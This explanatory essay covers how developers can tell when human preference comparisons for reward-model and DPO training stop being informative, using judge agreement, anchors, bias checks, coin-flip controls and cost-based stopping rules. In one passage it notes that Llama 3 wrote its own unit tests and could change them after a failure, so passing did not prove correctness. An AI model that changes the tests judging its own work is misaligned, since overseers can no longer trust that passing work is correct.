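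The clearest case of convergence, which involves no human judges, comes from *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In the method it studies, a model scores its own responses and then trains with DPO on the best and worst. Over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between GPT-4o-mini's quality scores for the chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of them became more alike. But the difference in one AI judge's scores can also shrink because the scores bunch together near the top of the scale, so people would need to confirm the size of the effect.

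### Have two people judge the same pair

The most direct check is to take a random sample of new pairs and have a second person judge each one without seeing the first answer. If the better response wins with probability $p$, two independent judges agree with probability

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1)^2$$

| Quality gap (logits) | Two judges agree | Pairs needed to tell this from 50% |
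|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | about 11 |
| 1 | 61% | about 84 |
| 0.5 | 53% | about 1,070 |
| 0.1 | 50.1% | about 620,000 |

With the number of pairs in the last column, the expected agreement is 1.96 standard errors above 50%, which gives only an even chance of detecting that it exceeds 50%. An 80% chance requires about twice as many pairs, or 2,200 at a gap of 0.5. This check can't distinguish a gap of 0.1 from a perfect tie, but most purposes don't require that.

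Using three judges per pair instead of two saves money, because three judgements of a pair give three comparisons between judges instead of one. About 360 pairs with three judges each (1,070 judgements) provide as much evidence that the judges aren't choosing at random as 1,070 pairs with two judges each (2,140 judgements). But the smaller set of pairs represents the batch less well.

A batch with an agreement rate near 50% can still contain useful pairs, because the rate is an average. If 10% of the pairs have a gap of 2 logits and the rest are exact ties, judges agree on 53% of pairs, the same as if every pair had a gap of 0.5. The developer should look for the useful pairs by type of prompt. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of about 40,000 human comparisons, most ratings of general, science and coding responses expressed a clear preference, while the multilingual ratings clustered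 around "equal". A developer who added more multilingual prompts might therefore see more ties even if the policy hadn't changed.

Opposite tastes can also cause a false alarm. If half the annotators prefer one response by 2 logits and half prefer the other by the same amount, two randomly chosen annotators agree 50% of the time. But one person who judges the pair twice gives the same answer 79% of the time, so it helps to have some annotators repeat their judgements after a few days. Annotators who agree with themselves but not with each other have different tastes, while those who don't agree with themselves probably have no preference.

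*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Ten people compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, and repeated some of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases where they had called it much better, and in 17 of 29 where they had called it slightly better. The difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so it could be due to chance. Switching to "about the same" counted as a change of mind, so random choices would match the original preference less than 50% of the time.

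How strongly annotators say they prefer a response may not be a reliable substitute for repeat comparisons. In Meta's data, stated strength went with large differences in the reward model's accuracy. But *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether strength predicted another annotator's choice in HelpSteer3, and agreement was only 3.65 percentage points higher for strong preferences than for weak ones. When the test reused the annotations that had produced the label, agreement was 100% at every strength, so a second judgement is useful only if it played no part in choosing the label.

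Ties need to stay in the counts. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that ties were more common between pairs of chatbots when the preference was smaller (a correlation of −0.575), so dropping ties removes mainly close calls and makes the batch look more decisive than it was.

High agreement can also mislead, because annotators may share a bias. If they all favoured longer responses by 0.8 logits, as the AI judges in PRIMEAPE did, two of them would agree on 57% of pairs of equally good responses, more often than on pairs with a real quality gap of 0.5 logits. So a developer should also check how often the longer response wins, and whether judges still agree when the two responses are about the same length.

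### Mix in pairs with known answers

Low agreement is evidence of convergence only if judges still do as well as before on older pairs. A developer can check this by mixing in unmarked anchor pairs from earlier batches whose quality gaps have been established by many judgements.

The developer knows which response in each anchor pair is better, so they can count correct choices instead of agreements, which requires far less data. At a gap of 0.5, a judge picks the better response 62% of the time, and about 65 judgements are enough to distinguish that from guessing. Checking agreement at the same gap requires more than 2,000.

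The gaps should be estimated from votes that weren't used to choose the anchors. Suppose a developer picks anchors on which five earlier judges were unanimous. Five judges are unanimous on about 10% of pairs with a gap of 0.5, so the set will include some of these pairs by luck. New judges will agree with each other on those pairs only 53% of the time, and the judging will appear to have become worse.

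Chatbot Arena provides a natural test of this method because some of its models never changed. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of such models between May 2023 and August 2024. They found that people had become harder to please, though their preferences between the models had not weakened. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who chose "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. The share of ties did not change, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed level.

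Across all models, the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%, although an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Rising standards hid most of the improvement. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the monthly change in standards from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average rise in "both are bad" votes for each unchanged model fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. So a developer who tracks absolute verdicts, such as "both bad" or a score out of ten, needs anchors even more than one who tracks only choices.

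Judging can get worse even when results on anchors stay steady. Annotators may remember pairs they have seen before. Wide-gap anchors may stay easy for annotators who have stopped noticing subtle errors, so some anchors should have gaps of about 0.5 to 1 logit. If new responses are twice as long as old ones, annotators may do well on short anchors but struggle with the new pairs. Anchors similar in length to the new responses would help rule this out.

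Unlike repeated questions, anchors can expose annotators who consistently misread a criterion, if the developer chose the known answers to match the criterion's intended meaning. Attention checks are not a substitute, since Ghafouri and colleagues still found inconsistent ratings among annotators who had passed them.

### Swap the order and check for near-copies

The second judge should see the two responses in the opposite order. Suppose two responses are equally good, but judges favour whichever comes first by 0.5 logits. Two judges who see the same order will agree 53% of the time, just as they would if one response were really better by 0.5 logits. If one judge sees the reverse order, they will agree 47% of the time.

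Position bias can be much larger with AI judges. If appearing first is worth 1.4 logits, as Xu and colleagues found for two Claude models, two judgements of an equally good pair agree 68% of the time when the order stays the same and 32% when it is swapped. Agreement well below 50% after a swap is a sign of position bias. This bias can hide a real difference, since agreement after a swap is still only 34% if one response is better by 0.5 logits. When agreement is this low, the developer should count how often each response wins across both orders.

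Measuring how similar two responses are helps explain why people can't choose between them, but responses to the same prompt get high similarity scores even when their ideas differ, with a median of about 0.7 in Schaeffer and colleagues' data. The developer should therefore collect pairs with different ideas for the prompts in use and set the similarity threshold so that only 5% of those pairs exceed it.

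If many pairs are near-copies, the developer knows that the policy is repeating itself. But similarity doesn't measure quality, so the pairs may still be ties even when few are near-copies.

### Measure what the batch adds to the reward model

When raters split evenly between two different responses, their choices can still teach a reward model how people trade one merit against another, so low agreement alone doesn't show that new comparisons have stopped adding information. The developer also has to train one reward model with the newest batch and one without it, and compare them on pairs that neither has seen. The test should include both pairs from the current policy and pairs whose responses differ more, because learning a trade-off from close pairs may help mostly on those less similar pairs.

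The gain on close pairs will look small even if it is real. If the better response wins with probability $p$ and a reward model picks the better response with probability $a$, it matches a single annotator's choice with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2a-1)(2p-1)$$

Measured accuracy therefore rises by $2p-1$ times any improvement in $a$. At a gap of 0.5 logits, a reward model that becomes 4 percentage points better at finding the better response gains about 1 point in measured accuracy. At a gap of 0.1, it gains 0.2 points. Meta held out 1,000 pairs per batch for Llama 2, so a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

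Nie and colleagues ran into this problem with pairs that three annotators had judged. When they tested against one randomly chosen answer per pair, training a reward model on new data appeared to barely change its accuracy, which went from 59.0% to between 58.9% and 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. Unanimous pairs make a better test set, though they are also easier. They aren't necessary for training, since reward models trained on single answers did about as well as one trained only on unanimous pairs.

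The gain per batch often shrinks while new comparisons are still adding information. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model's accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. If each doubling adds 2 percentage points, the second of several equal batches adds 2 points, but the eleventh adds less than 0.3. A fairer test is to compare a model trained on all the data with one trained on a random half, because under this trend the expected gain from a doubling stays the same.

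A reward model's confidence can help explain low accuracy. When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model only on helpfulness data, its accuracy closely matched what the Bradley–Terry formula predicted from its scores. Suppose a model is right on 55% of new pairs. If its scores predicted 55%, it gave the paired responses similar scores, and they may well be close in quality. If its scores predicted 75%, the model is overconfident about the new responses and probably needs more comparisons of them. A correct prediction of 55% doesn't prove convergence, since an outdated model may give similar scores to responses that people find very different.

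Gains in accuracy can mislead when they reflect quirks of one batch. In Nie and colleagues' data, training on later batches did little to improve accuracy on the earliest one. They infer that each batch contained fairly distinct preferences. Some of these may be worth learning, but a reward model could also become more accurate by learning the habits of whichever annotators worked that month. Testing it on pairs judged by other annotators would show whether this had happened.

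### Run the same analysis on coin flips

Developers can use coin flips to test the whole monitoring procedure, not just adaptive selection. They keep the prompts, responses and settings the same, replace the batch's labels with coin flips, and repeat every later step.

A reward model usually learns nothing from random labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained entirely on random labels scored 53% and 45% on two benchmarks, where guessing gives 50%. But they scored 67% on one of the four categories in the first benchmark. Someone who looked only at that category might have thought the labels were good.

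One random run is not enough to show how much results vary by chance. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) shuffled the preference weights among responses ten times for each of four combinations of model and dataset. The real preferences increased the model's margin in favour of preferred responses more than any of the 40 shuffles did. With ten shuffles, a useless set of labels would still beat all ten one time in 11, so a developer who wants to limit that risk to 5% needs 19 shuffles.

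The control matters most when the developer judges a batch by how much the policy improves. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), random rewards did little for a Llama model or made it worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that Qwen had seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could complete 55% of them, while Llama could complete only 4%. For DPO, *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) describes a suitable control that pairs two different correct responses to the same prompt and picks the winner at random.

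Beating the coin flips shows that the labels contain a pattern, but the pattern may not reflect quality. Labels from judges who consistently prefer longer responses would also pass easily. Such a bias can do more harm than random errors. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), DPO's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.3% when the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random, and to 51.7% when the flips depended on length.

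### From raw counts to a verdict

Suppose a developer has collected a batch of 20,000 comparisons. In the first batch, two judges agreed on 68% of pairs. The developer now runs all the checks, always showing repeated pairs in the opposite order, and gets these invented counts:

| Check | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges agree on a new pair | 618 of 1,200 | 51.5% |
| Judges pick the better response in anchor pairs with a gap of 1 | 284 of 400 | 71% |
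| One person gives the same answer a week later | 162 of 300 | 54% |
| The response shown first wins | 1,272 of 2,400 | 53% |
| The longer response wins | 1,296 of 2,400 | 54% |
| Similarity is above the 5% threshold | 264 of 1,200 | 22% |
| A new response beats one from the first batch | 435 of 500 | 87% |
| Reward model predicts choices on new pairs, without the batch | 1,030 of 2,000 | 51.5% |
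| Reward model predicts choices on new pairs, with the batch | 1,046 of 2,000 | 52.3% |

The 95% interval for agreement on new pairs is 48.7% to 54.3%, far below the first batch's 68%. The rate on the anchors was 71%, with a standard error of about 2 points, against an expected 73%, so the judging may not have changed at all. At worst, about 28% of the answers are now guesses. That would lower agreement on pairs like those in the first batch from 68% to 59%, which is still above the interval for new pairs, so careless judging can't explain the result.

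Strong but opposite tastes can't explain the low agreement between raters either, because the same person's repeat judgments of a pair hardly agree. The order in which the responses are shown has little effect, and reversing it keeps any such effect from raising agreement. Even if the preference for longer responses were pure bias, it would raise agreement on tied pairs to only 50.3%. Pairs of near-copies have become more common but still make up less than a quarter of the total. The new responses also clearly beat the old ones, so the policy hasn't converged on something bad.

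The two reward models disagree on 300 of the test pairs. The one trained with the batch is right on 158 of them and the other on 142, a gain of 0.8 percentage points with a standard error of 0.9. On a more varied set of 2,000 pairs, the gain is 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.5. The developer also retrains 19 times with coin flips in place of the batch's labels, and four of these runs gain more than 0.8 points on the first test set. So the batch added nothing detectable, although the data can't exclude a gain of about 2.5 points.

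Before stopping, the developer breaks down the 1,200 pairs by type of prompt. Judges agreed on 95 of the 150 mathematics pairs, or 63%, and on 523 of the other 1,050, or 49.8%. A rate of 63% is more than three standard errors above 50%, which is unlikely to be chance even if the developer looked at half a dozen types. Comparisons have therefore probably stopped adding information on most prompts, but not on mathematics. The checks took 2,400 judgements beyond the batch, plus those for the test pairs. Without the breakdown, the developer would have stopped collecting comparisons on the mathematics prompts, where people could still tell the responses apart.

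## Make comparisons informative again, or stop collecting them

A developer whose judges split evenly on most prompts can change the responses, change the question, help the judges or stop. The right choice depends on why the judges can't choose. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, consider a policy that writes two responses to a prompt and a judge who keeps one of them. On average, the response the judge keeps is better than a randomly chosen one by

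$$\text{gain} = \mu \times \nu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average difference in quality between two responses. Skill, $\nu$, is how far the judge's chance of picking the better response exceeds one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality.

If two responses differ by 0.5 logits and judges pick the better one 62% of the time, the gain is 0.5 × 0.12, or 0.06 logits. Widening the gap to 1 logit raises the gain to 0.23, because the better response is better by more and judges pick it more often. For the original pair, a tool that made judges right 80% of the time would raise the gain from 0.06 to 0.15. When $\mu$ is close to zero, better judges can't help. When judges tend to prefer the worse response, $\nu$ is negative and more varied responses increase the harm.

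### Get responses that differ

If the responses are near-copies, the easiest remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that at high temperatures, responses to multilingual prompts could be more creative but sometimes switched language for no reason. Raising the temperature may also change only the wording, since training can narrow the content of a model's responses without narrowing their vocabulary, as it did with Olmo 3.

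In each round, Meta also had several models trained on different mixes of data, and took the two responses to each prompt from two different models. *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar approach with models of various sizes. A reward model or AI judge then filtered the responses so that annotators saw a range of quality.

An old or weak model is an easy source of different responses, but they may differ only because they are bad. *AIR* (2025) trained policies with DPO on pairs that had similar rating gaps but different overall quality. Training on high-scoring pairs, such as 9 and 7, beat training on low-scoring pairs, such as 3 and 1, by 9.35 points across benchmarks. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred response limits what DPO can achieve, and that making the rejected response worse helps little once the two differ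 enough.

Editing widens the gap between responses by improving the better one. After choosing a response, some of Meta's annotators improved it, either directly or by giving the model feedback. This produced three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Baichuan's annotators rewrote the best response only when it fell short of a set standard.

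When two responses are nearly equal, paying for one edit may well be better than spending the same money on comparisons. *Beemo* (2024) paid expert editors about $20 an hour to check facts and improve chatbot responses, so a 20-minute edit would cost about $6.70. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) paid crowd workers $0.25 to compare two summaries, so the same $6.70 would buy about 27 comparisons. But if two responses were 0.1 logits apart, a majority of 27 judges would still pick the wrong one about 40% of the time.

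Not every edit is an improvement, so a second annotator should compare the edited response with the original without knowing which is which. The two responses will also be similar, which can lead DPO to make both less likely. Meta added a term to the DPO loss that rewards giving the chosen response a high probability, partly to prevent this. In *HelpSteer3* (2025), a model trained to imitate human edits often just copied the original response. The remedy was to train on pairs of good and bad edits, and to count an unchanged copy as a bad edit.

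Harder prompts can also make responses differ again, and Meta made its prompts more complex as Llama 3 improved. If a policy solves a school mathematics problem 15 times out of 16, two of its answers will differ in correctness only about 12% of the time, compared with 50% for a problem it solves half the time. *BEACON* (2025) leaves a prompt out of DPO training if all the sampled responses get the same reward. The harder prompts still need to resemble what users ask, or the policy will improve at the wrong things.

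### Compare the best and worst of several samples

Even when responses vary in quality, two chosen at random may be close. The developer can draw several, score them with a reward model, and show judges only the highest and the lowest. The table's figures hold if quality follows a bell curve and the reward model ranks the responses perfectly. The last two columns give the number of comparisons needed to establish the order of a pair with the expected gap in quality.

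| Samples per prompt | Expected gap (standard deviations) | Comparisons if the standard deviation is 0.1 logits | Comparisons if it is 0.5 logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1,210 | 52 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 370 | 19 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 190 | 12 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 130 | 10 |

Going from two samples to eight makes the gap 2.5 times as wide. For very close responses, this cuts the number of comparisons needed by a factor of about six. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the factor is closer to four, because comparisons between responses that are further apart carry less Fisher information.

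Real reward models make mistakes. If a model's scores correlate with true quality at $\rho$, the top-scoring response is better than the lowest-scoring one by only $\rho$ times the gap in the table. With eight samples and a correlation of 0.5, the difference is 1.42 standard deviations, and in about one pair in seven the higher-scoring response is the worse one.

The selector works worst when responses are nearly equal in quality, which is when a developer most needs it. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 logits and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest-scored and lowest-scored of eight responses will differ by 0.9 logits in score on average, but by only 0.09 in true quality, so the errors mostly determine which responses the judges see. If those errors come from a bias toward length, the judges will mainly compare long responses with short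 ones, and they can correct the reward model only if they don't share its bias.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested larger numbers of samples, with a reward model instead of human judges scoring the responses. Policies were trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. As the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, the policies mostly failed to improve, and some became worse. The researchers then picked responses at seven points in the reward distribution and, for each of four models, trained a policy on each of the 21 possible pairings.

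The response that worked best as the rejected one was usually about two standard deviations below the mean, rather than the very worst. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing it with a response two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about 3 percentage points better than the usual method. When the two responses were one and two standard deviations above the mean, the win rate was only 34.6%.

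The policy produces a response as bad as the worst of 200 only about once in 200 attempts, so learning to avoid such responses changes little of what users see. Training on the most extreme pairs also gave the lowest loss, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. Their practical recipe pairs the best of all the samples with the worst of five. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, but in a normal distribution it averages only 1.16 standard deviations below. The ideal choice of rejected response is therefore less certain than their main result suggests.

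Researchers disagree about whether wide or narrow gaps are better for DPO. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that neither is best in general, because the ideal rejected responses depend on how the policy needs to change. When people are the judges, four to eight samples provide most of the benefit in the table. Some pairs should still be random, so that the reward model also learns about the responses the policy usually writes.

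### Ask about one quality at a time

A developer can get more information from a pair that splits annotators by asking about each quality separately. Annotators split evenly on the earlier pair, in which one response was 2 logits better for detail and the other was 2 logits better for clarity. If the developer instead asks which response is more detailed and then which is clearer, 88% of answers to the first question will pick the more detailed response, and 88% of answers to the second will pick the clearer one.

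Motwani and colleagues calculate how much information about a single criterion is lost in an overall verdict. If judges weigh $K$ criteria equally, a gap on one criterion counts for only $1/K$ of its size in the verdict. Fisher information scales with the square of that fraction, so the verdict gives about $1/K^2$ as much information about the criterion as a direct question would, or one sixteenth as much with four criteria.

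The real advantage is smaller, because a direct question covers only one criterion. Four direct questions, one per criterion, give four times as much information about each criterion as four overall verdicts. They give no more information about the overall score if the criteria count equally and judges are equally consistent on both kinds of question. Direct questions are therefore most useful when the developer wants to know what to improve, or when judges are more consistent about a single criterion than about overall quality.

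Gray, Rahat and colleagues developed such a method for essays and coursework in *Bayesian Active Learning for Comparative Judgement* (2025). Their earlier software kept one probability distribution per pair, and this version keeps one for each criterion. It combines the distributions using the weights in the mark scheme, then picks the pair with the greatest total uncertainty across the criteria.

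The researchers tested the method on simulated judgements of English essays and student web pages, using three criteria for each. With the original weights, it usually matched or beat ordinary overall judging. When they varied the weights, overall judging did as well or better, with one decision per pair instead of three. The reason to use separate criteria is therefore the feedback they provide, and the evidence so far comes only from simulated judges.

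A mark scheme sets how much each criterion counts, but a chatbot developer usually has to learn this from people's choices. Judgments of detail and clarity alone don't show which response users would prefer. The developer should keep asking for an overall choice on some pairs, particularly those where the criteria favor different responses.

AI judges can answer the extra questions cheaply. Motwani and colleagues had a small Qwen model compare its own stories on one criterion at a time, adding a new criterion every 100 training steps. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On one writing benchmark, the trained model beat the original 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on scores from a fixed list of criteria. The two training methods differ in several ways, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking separate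 questions.

In *CriterAlign* (2026), AI judges predicted people's preferences between pieces of code slightly more accurately when they compared the two responses on each criterion (61.8%) than when they gave one overall verdict (60.4%). Scoring each response separately on each criterion gave an accuracy of 55.0% at best. Skipping some criteria saves little judging. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) chose the most informative criteria by their Fisher information and could leave about 20% unjudged with little effect on the training signal, compared with 9% when criteria were chosen at random.

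### Help judges see the difference

Sometimes one response is clearly better but the judges can't tell. If one of two proofs contains an error that most annotators miss, they may pick the correct proof only 55% of the time, and establishing the order would take nearly 400 judgements. If experts or tools raised this to 80%, about 12 judgements would be enough, so an expert could cost 30 times as much per judgement and still be cheaper overall.

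Experts can concentrate on disputed pairs. In a simulation with ten essays, Gray and colleagues (2025) sent the pairs with the weakest agreement to a principal marker. This corrected two of the three pairs that were in the wrong order. But it works only when an expert can see something the other judges missed. If two essays are equally good, an expert's decision makes an arbitrary order look settled.

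For code, the developer can often run the program instead of asking anyone to judge it. Meta checked about a million synthetic coding dialogues with automatic tools and unit tests, which run a program and check its output. When a solution failed, Llama 3 tried to fix it, and about 20% of solutions were wrong at first but right after revision. Llama 3 also wrote the tests and could change them after a failure, so passing them did not prove the code was correct.

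AI assistance can help people check facts, but the kind of assistance matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people and an AI system to check 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

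When raters also saw search results and quotations that the AI had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely too much on the AI. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading forms of assistance made them less accurate.

The 1.6-point gain from dividing the work may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. The raters also checked single sentences rather than comparing responses. Still, the results support showing people the evidence but not the AI's verdict when they judge difficult pairs, and continuing to test whether the assistance helps.

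### Replace comparisons with marks

If comparison works well mainly because several judges see each response, ordinary marks from several judges might work just as well. Benton and Gallacher tested this in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, using the 150 essays from Vitello and Bramley's study of adaptive pairing. Seventeen examiners had also marked every essay. For each pair in the random comparisons, Benton and Gallacher replaced the judge's choice with the essay a particular examiner had marked higher, or picked a winner at random if the marks were equal.

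Scores from these artificial comparisons predicted pupils' results in other English assessments about as well as scores from the real ones. Putting two essays side by side had apparently not improved the examiners' judgement. The advantage over a single mark came from combining many judgements and adjusting for differences between examiners. Comparison also took about as much time per essay as having three examiners mark it, but predicted other results only as well as two. (The marking times were rough, because they came from a questionnaire.)

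Walland and Benton (2026) timed several methods in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*. Fifteen examiners assessed three sets of 150 English essays. They compared pairs in one set and ranked packs of ten in another. In the third, they used a simplified mark scheme, choosing one broad level for content and another for technical accuracy, without giving an exact mark within each level.

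| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with marks for another essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 149 | 0.50 to 0.73 (from earlier studies) | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Levels only | 2 | 104 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Levels only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Pairs | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pairs | 18 | 548 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

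Grading with levels by three examiners took about half as long as making ten pairwise judgements per essay and predicted the other marks equally well. The reliabilities are not strictly comparable because the methods use different scales. Each method was also used on different essays, and the differences between the three new methods' correlations were not statistically significant.

Ranking a pack of ten essays took about 31 minutes and gave results for 45 pairs, which would have taken 164 minutes to judge separately. But an examiner who misreads one essay can get nine of those pairs wrong. With the maximum number of packs, reliability reached 0.92, but the correlation with the other essay was only 0.64. The sample may be part of the reason, since ordinary marks also predicted least well for these essays.

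For varied responses, several quick ratings may therefore be a better use of effort than pairwise comparisons. Ratings on separate criteria are also more flexible. As *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a developer can work out which response should win from the responses' ratings, but can't recover the ratings from the winner.

Two nearly equal responses will usually get the same rating, but a direct comparison can still find a difference between them, as it did when GPT-5 compared responses it had rated equally. Ratings also drift as people's standards rise, so they need anchors. *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report* (2025), on a speech model, describes using ratings mainly to find wide gaps. Annotators rated 20 responses to each prompt from 1 to 5, and the developers kept only pairs more than 3 points apart. If all the ratings were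 whole numbers, every remaining pair had one response rated 5 and one rated 1.

However developers combine several judgements, they should keep the ones that disagree. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected three to five answers per pair and averaged the three that agreed most. If five annotators could only choose A or B, at least three would always agree, so this rule would make the preference look unanimous even between equally good responses. The dataset's scale of preference strength makes the problem less extreme, but the rule still hides close calls.

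### Stop when the next batch costs more than it is worth

Organisers of comparative essay grading usually set the number of comparisons in advance because, as Gray and colleagues noted in 2024, comparative judgement has no natural measure of when to stop. In a 2025 study, they proposed one called the expected agreement percentage, which is twice the expected distance between a pair's winning rate and one half. Judging stops when this percentage is high enough.

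This works badly for near-ties. The percentage starts at 50% before anyone has judged the pair. If the true gap is 0.1 logits, the percentage falls towards 5% as judgements accumulate. The researchers' example threshold of 95% requires a winning rate of about 97.5%, or a gap of 3.7 logits, so an organiser who waited for every pair to reach it would never finish.

A better rule is to collect the next batch only if the expected improvement is worth the cost. Zhao and Jun measured improvement in a way that suits this decision. For each of 1,000 held-out prompts, they sampled eight responses from a policy, chose one with their reward model, and used two other reward models to score how much better it was than a random choice. A developer can run this test on reward models trained with and without the latest batch. People couldn't measure such small gains directly, since detecting a difference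 of 0.01 logits takes about 150,000 comparisons. The scoring models may be biased too, so the developer should check a sample of the chosen responses by hand.

If each doubling of the data adds about the same gain $g$, then after $N$ comparisons the next one adds about $g/(N\ln 2)$. With $V$ as the value of a one-logit improvement and $c$ as the cost of a comparison, it pays to continue until

$$N = \frac{Vg}{c\,\ln 2}$$

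Halving the cost of a comparison doubles the number worth collecting.

The developer from the earlier example has 20,000 comparisons, one eighth of them on mathematics prompts. Walland and Benton's examiners took 3.65 minutes per pair, or about $1.20 at $20 an hour. If the developer would pay $120,000 to raise the policy's win rate against its current version by one percentage point, a full logit is worth $3 million, because one point is about 0.04 logits near even odds. If mathematics accounts for one eighth of what users ask, a logit of improvement there is worth $375,000. The measured gains below are invented.

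| | Mathematics | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per batch | 2,500 | 17,500 |
| Cost | $3,000 | $21,000 |
| Gain from the latest batch, with standard error (logits) | 0.030 ± 0.010 | 0.001 ± 0.002 |
| Value of that gain | $11,250 | $2,625 |
| 95% interval for the value | $3,900 to $18,600 | below $12,900 |

Even the lowest value in the interval is above the cost for mathematics prompts, but for the other prompts even the highest value is well below it, so the developer should stop buying comparisons on those.

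The next mathematics batch will add less than the last. If the latest was the fifth of equal size, it increased the data by a quarter and added 0.030 logits, or about 0.093 per doubling. By the formula, comparisons are worth collecting up to a total of about 42,000, or 17 batches. The estimate of $g$ is rough, so the developer should update it along the way, but not after every batch, because the 2,400 extra judgements for a full set of checks cost $2,880, almost as much as the mathematics batch itself.

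The $21,000 saved on the other prompts would pay for 1,050 hours of editing, or about 3,150 edited responses at 20 minutes each. Before spending it all, the developer could try a few hundred edits, a set of harder prompts and some best-and-worst pairs, and measure the gain per dollar from each in the same way. If none is worth the money, the developer can leave those other prompts alone until the policy changes or users start asking for something new.
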